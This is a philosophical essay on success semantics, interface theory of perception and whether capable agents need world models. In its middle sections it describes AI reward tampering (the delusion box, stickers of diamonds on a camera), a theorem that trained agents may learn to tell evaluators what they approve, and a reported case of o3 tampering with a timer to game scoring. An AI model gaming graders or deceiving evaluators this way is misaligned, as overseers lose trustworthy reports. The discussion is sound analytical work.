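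Bertrand Russell objected to James that some false beliefs are useful and some true ones are useless. He added that it is often harder to find out whether a belief is useful than whether it is true. This seems right. A false forecast of rain might keep a man at home on the day of a pile-up on his usual road. He could check the forecast by looking out of the window, but to learn whether believing it was useful, he would have to work out everything that would have happened if he had gone out.

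James protested that his critics had misunderstood him. Later pragmatists, such as Cheryl Misak, reply that they only want to explain how people use the concept of truth when they assert and investigate things, not to define it. That avoids Russell's counterexamples but leaves open what makes a belief true. Peirce's version has a different problem, which he called buried secrets. Presumably Julius Caesar either sneezed on his tenth birthday or didn't, but no investigation will ever settle which.

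### The chicken and the caterpillar

Success is better used to explain what a belief is about, as Frank Ramsey did in 1927. He imagined a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that we could therefore call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous, which is true if they are.

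James judged a belief by its results, whereas Ramsey used the results to work out what the belief is about. Whether the belief is true then depends on the caterpillars in his example. Ramsey's idea led to success semantics, a theory of what beliefs mean. J. T. Whyte gave the standard version in 1990, defining a belief's truth condition as whatever guarantees that, when the belief combines with any desire to cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire. Nanay (2012) quotes and criticises this definition in *Success semantics*.

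Suppose Ana has a mental state, S, and we want to know what it means. When she wants to drive somewhere, S makes her reach into the coat by the door. When she wants to keep her keys away from her toddler, S makes her move the coat to a higher hook. When she wants to lend her brother the car, S makes her hand him the coat. All three actions will work if her keys are in the coat (and nothing else goes wrong), so on Whyte's account S is the belief that her keys are in the coat. If she left the keys in the front door, S is false.

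The definition mentions any desire because a single desire doesn't settle what S means. If Ana only ever wanted to drive, S could just as well mean that the coat contains some key that starts the car, and a spare key would make it true. But a spare key in the coat wouldn't keep her own keys from the toddler if they were lying on the floor.

### What else has to go right

Ana could be right that her keys are in her coat and still fail to find them, because she might also believe, wrongly, that a guest's grey coat is hers and reach into its pocket. Simon Blackburn pointed out that even when someone gets a fact right, any amount of "rubbish in her head" may misdirect what she does about it. One could limit the definition of truth conditions by success to cases where her other beliefs are true, but it would then use truth to explain truth conditions.

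Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, replies that we should fix the truth conditions of all her beliefs together, as we solve simultaneous equations. Her belief about the keys combines with her belief about the grey coat when she goes for a drive, with her belief about the toddler's reach when she moves the coat, and with other beliefs when she does other things. Each action gives one equation, and the solution assigns truth conditions to her beliefs such that an action succeeds whenever all the beliefs behind it are true.

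That still leaves obstacles she has no beliefs about. Robert Brandom pressed this point in his 1994 paper "Unsuccessful Semantics". In Nanay's example, someone correctly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard, that the cupboard is in the kitchen and so on, but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked. All the relevant beliefs are true, but the person still fails to get the cookies.

Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. If the cupboard is locked, that belief is false, so the failure still comes from a false belief. Nanay objects to both ways of defining this "no-impediment" belief. If it is whatever belief people need in order to be motivated, its truth doesn't guarantee success, because people often try things that they think have only a chance of working. If it is defined as the belief whose truth would guarantee success when added to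 the others, then success follows by definition and the theory is uninformative.

Blackburn's own solution was to give up the guarantee. When an action does succeed, we can ask why, and the explanation of how Ana got her keys will mention that they were in the coat. Nanay restricts the theory to the simple states that directly guide bodily movement, and claims only that these are more likely to guide an action well when they are correct. This is closer to Ramsey, who did not mean his account to cover beliefs that people express in words. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that such revisions leave the theory's problems unsolved. Even if Blackburn or Nanay is right, success is only evidence about what a belief means, and true beliefs don't always lead to success.

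### Useful falsehoods, lucky successes and idle truths

False beliefs can help people. Papineau discusses the possibility that natural selection has disposed us to believe, just before a fight we can't avoid, that we won't get hurt. The belief is often false, but those who hold it don't flinch. This seems to be a problem for any theory that derives a belief's meaning from its benefits, since the purpose of this belief seems to be to help people in situations where it is false.

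Papineau answers that the belief has two purposes. The normal purpose of any belief is to guide action so that the agent's desires are satisfied, and this one also has the special purpose of stopping people from flinching. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unscratched than win. The belief that he is safe gets Cuthbert into the battle, where he is wounded. His genes may benefit, but he doesn't get what he wanted, and he would have got it only if the belief had been true. The answer seems correct as far as it goes, because the belief helps by steadying his nerves rather than by leading him to an action that suits the facts.

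Beliefs that serve special purposes may be common. In *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs*, Sommer, Musolino, and Hemmer discuss psychological findings that suggest the mind forms beliefs because they are useful rather than because they are true. They also warn that some apparent irrationality may come from limits on computation and from people's prior beliefs.

Lucky successes are less of a problem. A traveller might think the nine o'clock train leaves at ten past, but have a watch that is ten minutes fast. She arrives when her watch shows 9:10 and catches the train, though with an accurate watch she would have missed it. Her belief about the timetable is false, and success semantics doesn't imply otherwise, because it concerns the condition that would make actions based on that belief succeed in general.

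Many beliefs never lead to action, such as a belief about what some dinosaur ate on a particular day. Papineau points out that the definition only requires that an action based on the belief *would* succeed if the belief were true. The belief that all one's actions will fail is a harder case, because no action based on it could succeed if it were true. Papineau answers that the concepts in it, such as action and failure, also occur in beliefs that do guide people, such as the belief that a particular plan will fail. Once we know what the concepts contribute to those beliefs, we can combine them to get the meaning of the belief that all one's actions will fail.

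### When is a desire satisfied?

The most serious objection, I​n Papineau's view, is that the theory explains truth by assuming satisfaction. Ana's desire to have her keys in her hand is satisfied when her keys are in her hand, that is, when the world matches the desire. This is the same sort of relation as the one between a true belief and the world. Explaining satisfaction in turn as what results when people act on true beliefs would go round in a circle, and Papineau compares it to solving one equation with two unknowns. We could reinterpret Ana as wanting her wallet in her hand and believing that her wallet is in the coat. It would still hold that if her belief is true, reaching into the coat gets her what she wants. (This is Putnam's trick of shuffling objects again, with desires included.)

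Whyte therefore needed an account of satisfaction that didn't mention truth. He proposed that what satisfies a basic desire is what makes it go away and also makes the agent more likely to do the same thing next time. He added the second condition because a desire can go away without being satisfied. In an example from *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions*, a glass of sour milk may end a desire for food, but nobody would drink another one the next time they were hungry.

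Both parts can also hold when the desire isn't satisfied. Suppose Prema wants real cherries and someone sells her imitation ones that taste the same. Her desire goes away and she returns to the same seller, but she never had a cherry. Whyte tried to exclude this by considering only what would still have these effects on her if her senses were sharper. But it is hard to say which improvements count without already knowing that she wants cherries. Papineau adds that people can get what they want without reinforcing anything. Years of satisfying his desire for chocolate at the corner shop have not made him want to visit the shop for its own sake. He prefers to define satisfaction by the biological function of desires, as teleosemantics does for beliefs.

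"Success" can mean either that the world is as the agent wanted or that the agent has received the usual sign that it is. In the first sense, success is itself a kind of match with the world, so success semantics is a theory of how correspondence works rather than a replacement for it. In the second sense, an agent could track success without any notion of matching, but then an agent that wanted cherries would also succeed by getting imitations that produce the same sign.

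### An agent that can write its own inputs

Engineers often build machines to pursue the second kind of success. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring it a high reward, a number it receives along with its other inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what very capable agents would do if they could change those inputs.

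They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. At every step, the environment sends out an observation, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result. At first d leaves everything as it is. But the agent chooses d as part of its action, so it can make the box show it anything. Ring and Orseau considered four types of agent, which differ in what they maximise:

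- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward. It sets the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent wants to reach a goal as soon as possible, and its observations determine whether it has done so. It has the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next input correctly. It has the box produce something easy to predict.
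- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It doesn't use the box consistently, because inputs that it wrote itself can't tell it much about the world outside.

Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to such a box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which assumes a perfect reward whenever there is no box. Using the box is therefore worth more whenever P > 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this sure. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems, and the ideal agents they describe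 can't be computed.

The name "delusion box" is a little misleading, because the reinforcement-learning agent needs to replace only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged. It may know that the fridge is empty and that it set the reward to 1 itself. It could have highly accurate representations and no use for most of them. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do have to cut themselves off from accurate observations. The prediction-seeking agent is perhaps the most surprising, because it can predict accurately by making its inputs monotonous, even though accurate prediction sounds like a way of caring about truth.

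Whyte's definition gives an odd result for the reinforcement-learning agent if its only desire is for reward. Once the box is on, the agent gets the same reward whether or not there is milk in the fridge. Its success is guaranteed as long as the box keeps working, so on this definition its beliefs could only be about the box. To say that it still has beliefs about milk, we need some other account of what makes them about milk.

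### Goals about the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy based on how people seem to avoid the problem. While writing, he could not see his dogs but cared about their happiness. He judged how they were doing from his model of the world, in which they were resting in the kitchen. Watching a film changes what a person observes, but it updates their idea of a make-believe world, not of the real one. An agent could similarly first infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and then measure success by the states in that model.

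Hibbard's main example is a tiny environment with three hidden switches. They change in a regular pattern, but at every step there is a 1% chance that one of them breaks the pattern. The agent normally sees two of the switches, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches the state of the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. If p is the probability that the third switch is on, the agent's best guess has an expected score of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. While it watches the other two switches, it can keep that score close to 1. If it overwrites its inputs, it may miss a break in the pattern, and its guesses gradually become no better than a coin toss, with an expected score of 0.5. Hibbard proves that this agent will not overwrite its inputs.

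He showed this for particular examples, not for agents in general. In a fully predictable environment, an agent that had learned the pattern would gain nothing by continuing to look. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the model must then contain something that fits the description. For a goal like "John Smith is healthy", the agent must be able to find John Smith in its model and work out whether he is healthy. The model also has to be good. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, which is a much simpler problem than self-delusion.

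*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines a similar proposal, in which a reward function takes the agent's beliefs as its input. In its example, an agent earns reward for moving diamonds to a goal area and can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. The pictures earn as much reward as real diamonds if the reward depends on the camera image, but not if it depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are. The proposal works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function built for one would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal how the task is going, or its beliefs won't contain that information.

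This remedy clearly needs accurate representation, but that isn't enough, since the reinforcement-learning agent may have it too. The two agents differ in what their goals refer to. Hibbard's agent also has to foresee that overwriting its inputs would make its later guesses worse. To do that, it needs one quantity for the state of the hidden switch and another for its future estimate of that state, which is at least a rudimentary form of tracking belief and fact separately. But it needs this only for one switch, and never has to consider whether beliefs in general match the world. So resisting the delusion box doesn't seem to require a general concept of truth.

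### Satisfying the evaluator

People who train AI systems to answer questions usually have to reward the answers that an evaluator, perhaps a person, takes to be true, rather than the answers that are true. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved two theorems about what this can lead to. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent itself considers it most probable. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that instead gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable.

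Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that judges whether computer programs are correct, with a human engineer as the evaluator. Suppose the engineer always overlooks a certain subtle bug, and 5% of the training programs have it. An honest agent that spots every bug will agree with the engineer 95% of the time, while an evaluation simulator will agree 100% of the time. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it gets the best expected score available under every change in circumstances. Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and is dishonest. If the mistakes are random, no agent can predict them, so honest answers may still earn the most reward.

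The second theorem covers training in which the evaluator makes no mistakes. If none of the training programs have the subtle bug, the honest agent and the simulator both score 100%, and their behavior differs only later, when a program with the bug turns up. According to the theorem, if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, and the training method doesn't favor any robustly capable agent over another, then the method *may* produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that favor honest agents on some other basis, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers might base feedback on what they find inside the system.

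Both theorems assume a simplified setting in which the agent answers with a single best guess about the value of some variable, and the agent and its developers share a list of the variables that exist. The first theorem also requires that answers affect nothing except the score and that the best way of answering depends on the circumstances. Even then, it holds only for "almost all" such environments.

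A simulator may well have information about the bug, but it has learned to report what the evaluator will approve. That is roughly what truth would be if James's critics had read him correctly and the evaluator's approval were all that mattered. Peirce could reply that a more thorough investigation would find the bug, but the reward depends on the investigation the engineer actually carried out.

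Models have also satisfied graders without giving an answer that a person would accept. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring or otherwise cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In one case it was supposed to make a program run faster but tampered with the timer so that the program would look fast whatever its speed.

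## Does serving many tasks make an agent's perception accurate?

Success at some tasks depends on the world and not on an evaluator's opinion. An engineer may approve a program that has a bug, but a frog that lays its eggs in the wrong pool loses them. It is natural to expect success of the frog's kind to require accurate perception, and most vision scientists do expect this, according to Hoffman and Singh (2012) in *Computational evolutionary perception*. They quote David Marr, one of the founders of modern vision research, who held that human vision constructs "a true description of what is there".

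Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, thinks that serving many tasks does not make perception accurate. According to his interface theory of perception, the senses work like a computer desktop. The icon for a file may be blue and rectangular, but the file is neither, and the icon is useful partly because it hides the circuits that store the file. Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner (2023), in *Fusions of Consciousness*, add that we should take our perceptions seriously but not literally. The icon should be taken seriously because dragging it to the trash may delete the file. In their view, even shapes, objects and space are only icons.

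### One task and two colours

Hoffman's case rests on evolutionary models in which idealised creatures compete for payoffs. Each creature has an encoding, a fixed rule that turns states of the world into percepts. In this debate, an encoding usually counts as accurate, or "veridical", if it preserves some structure of the world, such as the order of quantities from small to large.

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues explain the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only in water of medium salinity. Suppose there are 11 levels of salinity, from fresh to very salty, with payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, and the frog sees every pool as either red or green.

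One frog sees salinity levels 1 to 6 as red and levels 7 to 11 as green. Its encoding preserves order, since every green pool is saltier than every red one, but it barely helps the frog choose where to lay eggs. Red pools have an average payoff of 11 and green pools 9.2. A second frog sees levels 4 to 8 as green and all the others as red. Its green pools average 17.6 and its red pools 4. If each frog has to choose between two random pools of different salinity, the first gets 10.7 on average and the second 13.9. No order-preserving encoding with two colours averages more than about 12. The second frog can't tell water that is too fresh from water that is too salty, but this doesn't hurt it, because its eggs do badly in both.

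The second frog wins only because colours are scarce. A frog with a separate percept for each of the 11 levels could learn which ones suit its eggs and do as well as any frog can. But detailed perception may take more time and energy, and *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) includes these in its models. In one game, agents choose among three territories that each hold between 1 and 100 units of food. An agent that sees only whether a territory has more than 58 units can expect about 69.7 units if it chooses first. If it saw the exact amounts, it could expect 75.5. So if the extra time and energy needed to see exact amounts are worth more than about six units of food, the agent does better with the coarser view. That view still preserves order, however, so this game favours less detail but not distortion. Distortion helps when the best amount lies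 in the middle, as it does for the frog.

Hoffman and four co-authors proved a more general result in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They compared a "truth" strategy, which uses a percept to estimate the state of the world and then acts on that estimate, with a "fitness-only" strategy, which maximises expected payoff given the percept. The fitness-only strategy does consistently better, and its advantage grows with the number of possible percepts.

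A strategy that maximises expected payoff must do at least as well as the truth strategy, because no strategy can have a higher expected payoff. The truth strategy can do worse because it settles on one estimate and ignores the other possibilities. Suppose a percept leaves a 60% chance that a pool is good, with a payoff of 20, and a 40% chance that it is deadly, with a payoff of −100. An agent that acts on the likelier possibility enters the pool and loses 28 on average. An agent that weighs both probabilities stays out, and those probabilities may be perfectly accurate. So the theorem seems to count against acting on a single best guess more than against representing the world accurately.

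Hoffman's argument also requires that payoffs fairly often fail to preserve the order of states in the world. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, give the example of oxygen, since both too little and too much can kill us. They also prove that as the numbers of states and payoffs grow, the proportion of payoff functions that preserve order approaches zero. With 11 states and three possible payoffs, there are 3¹¹ = 177,147 payoff functions, and only 153 of them never switch between rising and falling. But this count treats all functions as equally likely, including those that jump up and down at every step. Berke and colleagues point out that if payoffs jumped about like that, perceiving the quantity at all would be useless.

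### Accurate about what?

The second frog does get something right. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected on the blog Leiter Reports (2019) that the winning strategy in these models represents payoffs accurately. In his view, the models show one accurate representation beating another, rather than accuracy losing to inaccuracy. Ramsey and Millikan would probably agree, since on their accounts the frog's green percept means roughly that this pool is good for eggs, which is usually true when the frog sees green.

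Hoffman replied in *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (Leiter Reports, 2019) that percepts only have to be good enough to beat the competition, and don't represent payoffs accurately either. That may be so, but a rough representation can still be right most of the time.

However, accuracy about payoffs doesn't guarantee accuracy about anything else. In an example from Hoffman and Singh, the amount of food ranges from 0 to 100 and the payoffs peak at 25 and 75. An agent that sees four colours, one for each band of payoffs, can choose well between territories. But its best estimate of the amount of food is 50 whichever colour it sees, so it would fail at another task that required knowing the amount.

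### A frog that also has to eat

Suppose the frog eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. The second frog sees both the freshest and the saltiest pools as red, so it can't use color to tell which have the most nutritious larvae. Hoffman and Singh had suspected that having many tasks would not usually make an agent's perception more accurate. They expected perception to be a best fit to all the payoffs, and saw no reason why it should also fit the world. They left the question open until someone had built detailed models.

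Berke and colleagues built such a model with 11 ordered resources and two percepts, red and green. Each run began with 1,000 agents whose encodings, which assign a colour to each resource, were random. Only about 1% of the possible encodings preserve order. In each of 100 rounds, the agents chose among some of the resources, under a payoff function that could change from round to round. They always knew the current payoffs and could work out which colour was better on average, but they could not change their encodings. Agents with higher total payoffs then tended to have more offspring, which inherited their encodings, except that each resource's colour had a 0.1% chance of flipping. Berke and colleagues did 1,000 runs of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks. They left out payoff functions that only rise or only fall, because these trivially favour order-preserving encodings.

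Order-preserving encodings dominated in 8% of runs with one task, 12% with five, more than half by 200, and 97% with 2,000. In the one-task runs where they dominated, the best resources often lay towards one end, so grouping by payoff happened to preserve order.

Few animals have 200 separate uses for salinity, but the number of tasks matters less than how different they are. Berke and colleagues also ran simulations with only two tasks. Order-preserving encodings won about 10% of runs when the two payoff curves overlapped almost completely, 91% when they overlapped by half, and all runs when they overlapped by about a tenth.

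This makes sense if similar resources usually have similar payoffs, as they did here. An agent with only two colours must group some resources together, and grouping neighbours does little harm whichever task comes up. Grouping the two extremes is harmless for egg-laying but very harmful for some other tasks.

The winners were accurate only in a limited sense. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of all agents ended up with one colour for five or six resources at one end and the other colour for the rest. The first frog sees salinity in the same way, and it was bad at finding pools for its eggs. This encoding wins because it is a decent compromise over many tasks, though poor for some of them. Hoffman and Singh were therefore right to expect a best fit to the payoffs, but in these simulations the best fit also preserved order.

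### What it costs to confuse two states

Simulations can't say exactly which distinctions an agent needs. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, gives a mathematical answer. Each task f assigns a payoff f(w) to every state w of the world, and some tasks may be more common or more important than others. The task distance between two states is the mean squared difference of their payoffs over this distribution of tasks:

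σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²]

The agent knows its task but sees only a percept, from which it must estimate the payoff. Its best estimate is the average payoff of the states that share the percept, weighted by their probabilities. Dalla Riva evaluates an encoding by the mean squared error of these estimates, and proves that merging two states (giving them the same percept) increases this error exactly when the task distance between them is above zero. If the distance is zero, the two states have the same payoff on every task that comes up, so confusing them does no harm.

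Suppose the frog's pools have low, middle or high salinity, each with probability 1/3. The payoffs for these levels are (0, 1, 0) for egg-laying and (1, 0, 0) for feeding. If the frog only lays eggs, the task distance between low and high is (0 − 0)² = 0, and merging them costs nothing. If it feeds half the time, the distance is ½ × (0 − 0)² + ½ × (1 − 0)² = 1/2. When two states with probabilities π₁ and π₂ share a percept, the cost is

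π₁π₂ / (π₁ + π₂) × σ²(w₁, w₂),

which here is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. We can check this directly. When the frog is feeding, the merged percept appears two-thirds of the time, and its best guess is a payoff of 1/2. That guess is always off by 1/2, for a squared error of 1/4. The mean squared error is therefore 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 for feeding and zero for egg-laying, or 1/12 on average.

The costs for each possible merger are as follows:

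| Levels that share a percept | Egg-laying only | Feeding only | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 0 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Middle and high | 1/6 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Low and middle | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A frog with three percepts can distinguish all three levels without any loss. With only two percepts, it has to merge two of the levels. If it feeds more often than it lays eggs, it should merge middle and high, which preserves the order of the levels. It should merge low and high if it lays eggs more often, but this doesn't preserve the order. So when capacity is limited, having several tasks doesn't guarantee that the best encoding preserves order, and which encoding is best may depend on how often each task comes up.

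Dalla Riva's theory concerns whether an agent can tell states apart, not whether its percepts resemble those states. If the frog has three percepts, it makes no difference which one goes with which level. Whether the frog also represents middle as lying between low and high depends on how it then uses the percepts.

Dalla Riva also ran simulations, which suggest that agents can do very well while missing many real distinctions, so success is weak evidence of full accuracy. One set had 11 states and 11 percepts, so an agent could in principle distinguish every state. The proportion of agents that did so ranged from almost none to about 63%, and depended much more on the kind of tasks than on their number. Yet the mean error was low for every kind of task, and if anything it was highest where the most agents had fully accurate encodings. If two states differ only slightly in their payoffs,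 merging them does so little harm that selection can't remove the mergers as fast as mutation creates them.

### Can the encoding change with the task?

Berke and Dalla Riva both assume that the encoding stays the same from task to task. There is some evidence for this in human vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Berke and colleagues admit that psychologists disagree about how far goals can affect perception, and they claim only that if goals can't affect it, serving many tasks will make it more accurate.

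A machine could instead use a separate encoding for each task. A robot frog could load one when it lays eggs and another when it feeds, and each could distort salinity in whatever way suited its task. Dalla Riva accepts that Hoffman's result would then apply to each task separately. This would take a lot of resources with thousands of tasks, and Hoffman and Singh think that separate encodings for every kind of action would eventually be infeasible. They think an organism would more realistically have a few encodings, each for a group of similar tasks.

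Hoffman and colleagues replied to Berke by rejecting the idea of a single fixed encoding. They argue that one stimulus can produce several percepts at once. For example, someone stroking a kitten perceives both a visual kitten and a tactile one. They say we handle our many payoffs by grouping them into thousands of objects, not by seeing the truth.

This reply seems to help less than they suggest. Suppose the frog has one sense that detects whether salinity is middling and another that detects whether it is low, and both are always on. If only the first responds, salinity is middling. If only the second responds, it is low, and if neither does, it is high. Neither sense can distinguish all three levels alone, but the two together can, so they form a single fixed encoding with more percepts. The frog would miss a distinction only if it switched one sense off while using the other, or if no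 part of it could use both. The same is true of a machine with many specialised modules.

### Distinctions that no task uses

Even with unlimited percepts and a fixed encoding, selection favours only those distinctions that affect some task. If two pools differ only in a trace mineral that never matters to the frog, the frog doesn't need to tell them apart. Dalla Riva calls this limited kind of accuracy "ecological veridicality". A bat and a monkey in the same forest could both have it and still perceive quite different things.

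However, an agent's needs can change, and several critics think this favours accurate perception. The psychologist John Hummel, in the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, imagines an animal whose perception suits its needs perfectly on Wednesday. On Thursday the right amount of some resource is 75, but the animal can't distinguish this from 25, which is far too little. An animal that can roughly rank quantities from less to more can adapt.

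Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, using sparrows that eat worms. If the worms evolve to be smaller, a sparrow whose perception is tuned to the old payoffs will keep looking for the same number of worms, although it now needs more. In their model, creatures with payoff-tuned perception do better at first, but those with partly accurate perception overtake them as the environment changes. This result depends on how quickly perception can adapt. Angelucci and colleagues assume that retuning takes generations, whereas engineers might retrain a robot overnight. Experience of many old tasks also makes an agent more likely to have the distinctions it needs for a new one, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

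Order can also matter for a single goal if the agent can change its situation. Suppose the frog can swim upstream to fresher water or downstream to saltier water. Perceiving that the pool is bad is no longer enough, because the frog has to know which way to go. This objection seems strong, since most agents act on their surroundings instead of just choosing between options. To choose a direction well, the frog may also need to predict what swimming will do, which raises the question of whether it needs a world model.

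None of these objections addresses Hoffman's most radical claim, that space, time, objects and shapes are the wrong terms for describing reality. He and his co-authors make this claim in reply to Hummel in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*. The models can't test it because they assume a world with real quantities in a real order. Hummel complained that if the theory were true, we could never know it. Hoffman and colleagues reply to a related worry, that the argument undermines the mathematics and logic it relies on, by saying that it applies only to the senses. But the evidence that organisms exist and evolve also comes through the senses, so this reply doesn't seem to be enough.

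Whichever side is right about perception, an agent can encode its world accurately without having a concept of truth. An agent in Berke's simulations is little more than a list of 11 colours and a rule for choosing the better one. The same resource always produces the same colour, so no percept is a mistake by the agent's own standards. The agent also cannot represent its percepts as distinct from the resources they stand for. A frog that could distinguish every salinity would represent pools more accurately, but that alone would not enable it to think it had been wrong about one.

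## Must an agent that can reach many goals contain a model of its world?

A frog in water that is too salty could predict what would happen if it swam upstream, or it could swim a little way and find out. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the roboticist Brooks (1991) used the slogan "The world is its own best model" to recommend something like the second method for robots.

### Robots that just look

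Brooks was reacting to earlier robots such as Shakey, which researchers at SRI built in the late 1960s, and the Stanford Cart. These robots sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, and then planned a path through the model without sensing the world again. They were very slow, mostly because perception and model-building took so long. They also coped badly with change. As the sun moved, the shifting shadows made the Cart misjudge its position. Brooks's first robot, Allen, had no such model and checked its sensors continuously. He reports that it did better than the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation.

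Brooks's robots could have some memory, but they had no central description of the world with an entry for each object. He mentions a program called Pengi that kept track of "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now", regardless of whether it was the same bee as two minutes earlier. He thought this approach could eventually account for all intelligence, including human intelligence, though he called that an empirical question.

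Brooks's slogan is most convincing when applied to the current state of the world. A robot can look to see whether a chair is in its way, but to find out what would happen if it pushed the chair, it has to either push it or predict the result. Pushing is fine if a mistake would do little harm, but not if the chair is at the top of the stairs. So even if Brooks was right about the present, an agent with more ambitious goals might need to know in advance what its actions would do.

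### What it takes to count as general

Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent must contain a model of its world, in a setting quite favorable to Brooks's view. The agent can always see what state the environment is in, so it never needs to remember or infer it. There are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent might not know those probabilities.

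A goal in this setting is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then immediately turning on the dishwasher. Each sub-goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed by repairing a machine through a series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative.

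Two numbers, the maximum depth n and the failure rate δ, describe how capable the agent is. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must do so at least 60% of the time. The requirement concerns only results, so the agent doesn't have to reason, plan or have consistent preferences.

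### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. We want to learn this number without ever watching the door, just by giving the robot goals and seeing its first move. We offer it two ways to succeed:

- Raise your left arm, then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times.
- Raise your right arm, then push the door ten times, with the door opening more than k times.

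Whichever arm it raises, the robot then has to keep going back to the door and pushing it. Its only real decision is the first one, which amounts to a bet on how often the door will open. The chances of winning are as follows:

| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal robot raises its right arm for every k up to 6 and its left arm from 7 onwards. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives us an estimate of 0.7. A robot with δ = 0.5 may take the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It must still raise its right arm at 5 and its left arm at 8, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

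More pushes give a better estimate, because the proportion of times the door opens tends to get closer to 70%. Let P be the true probability, m the number of pushes and k* the value of k at which the agent switches. Richens and colleagues show that k* can't be further from mP than √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)). Dividing by m gives the error in the estimate P̂ = k*/m. Each push adds two sub-goals and the first move adds one, so the depth is n = 2m + 1, and the bound becomes

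|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) with n = 51 gives an error of at most 0.10. An agent with δ = 0.5 and n = 201 gives an error of at most about 0.07. The second bound is smaller, even though the agent is less reliable, because the agent can handle longer goals. For any δ below 1, the error can be as small as we like if n is large enough. The same method works for every action in every state, so we could estimate all the transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

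The reconstruction may still miss things that matter. Suppose the door jams and traps the robot once in a thousand pushes. With n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound on the error is about 0.006, six times the probability of a jam, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot's choices reflect this danger at all. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent could be optimal at all these goals without knowing which of two simultaneous features of the environment causes the other.

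This is much stronger than a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which people often quote as showing that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues note that the "model" in that result is just the regulator's rule for acting, and that a rule prescribing the same action in every state would qualify.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem needs goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent can be optimal for every goal that its next action must achieve, yet its choices put no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best. If it pushes a door rather than pulls it, we can infer that pushing is at least as likely to open it, but both probabilities could be close to 0 or close to 1. The frogs that chose a pool and received their payoff at once were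 in roughly this position, and they never needed to predict what would happen next, however many tasks they served.

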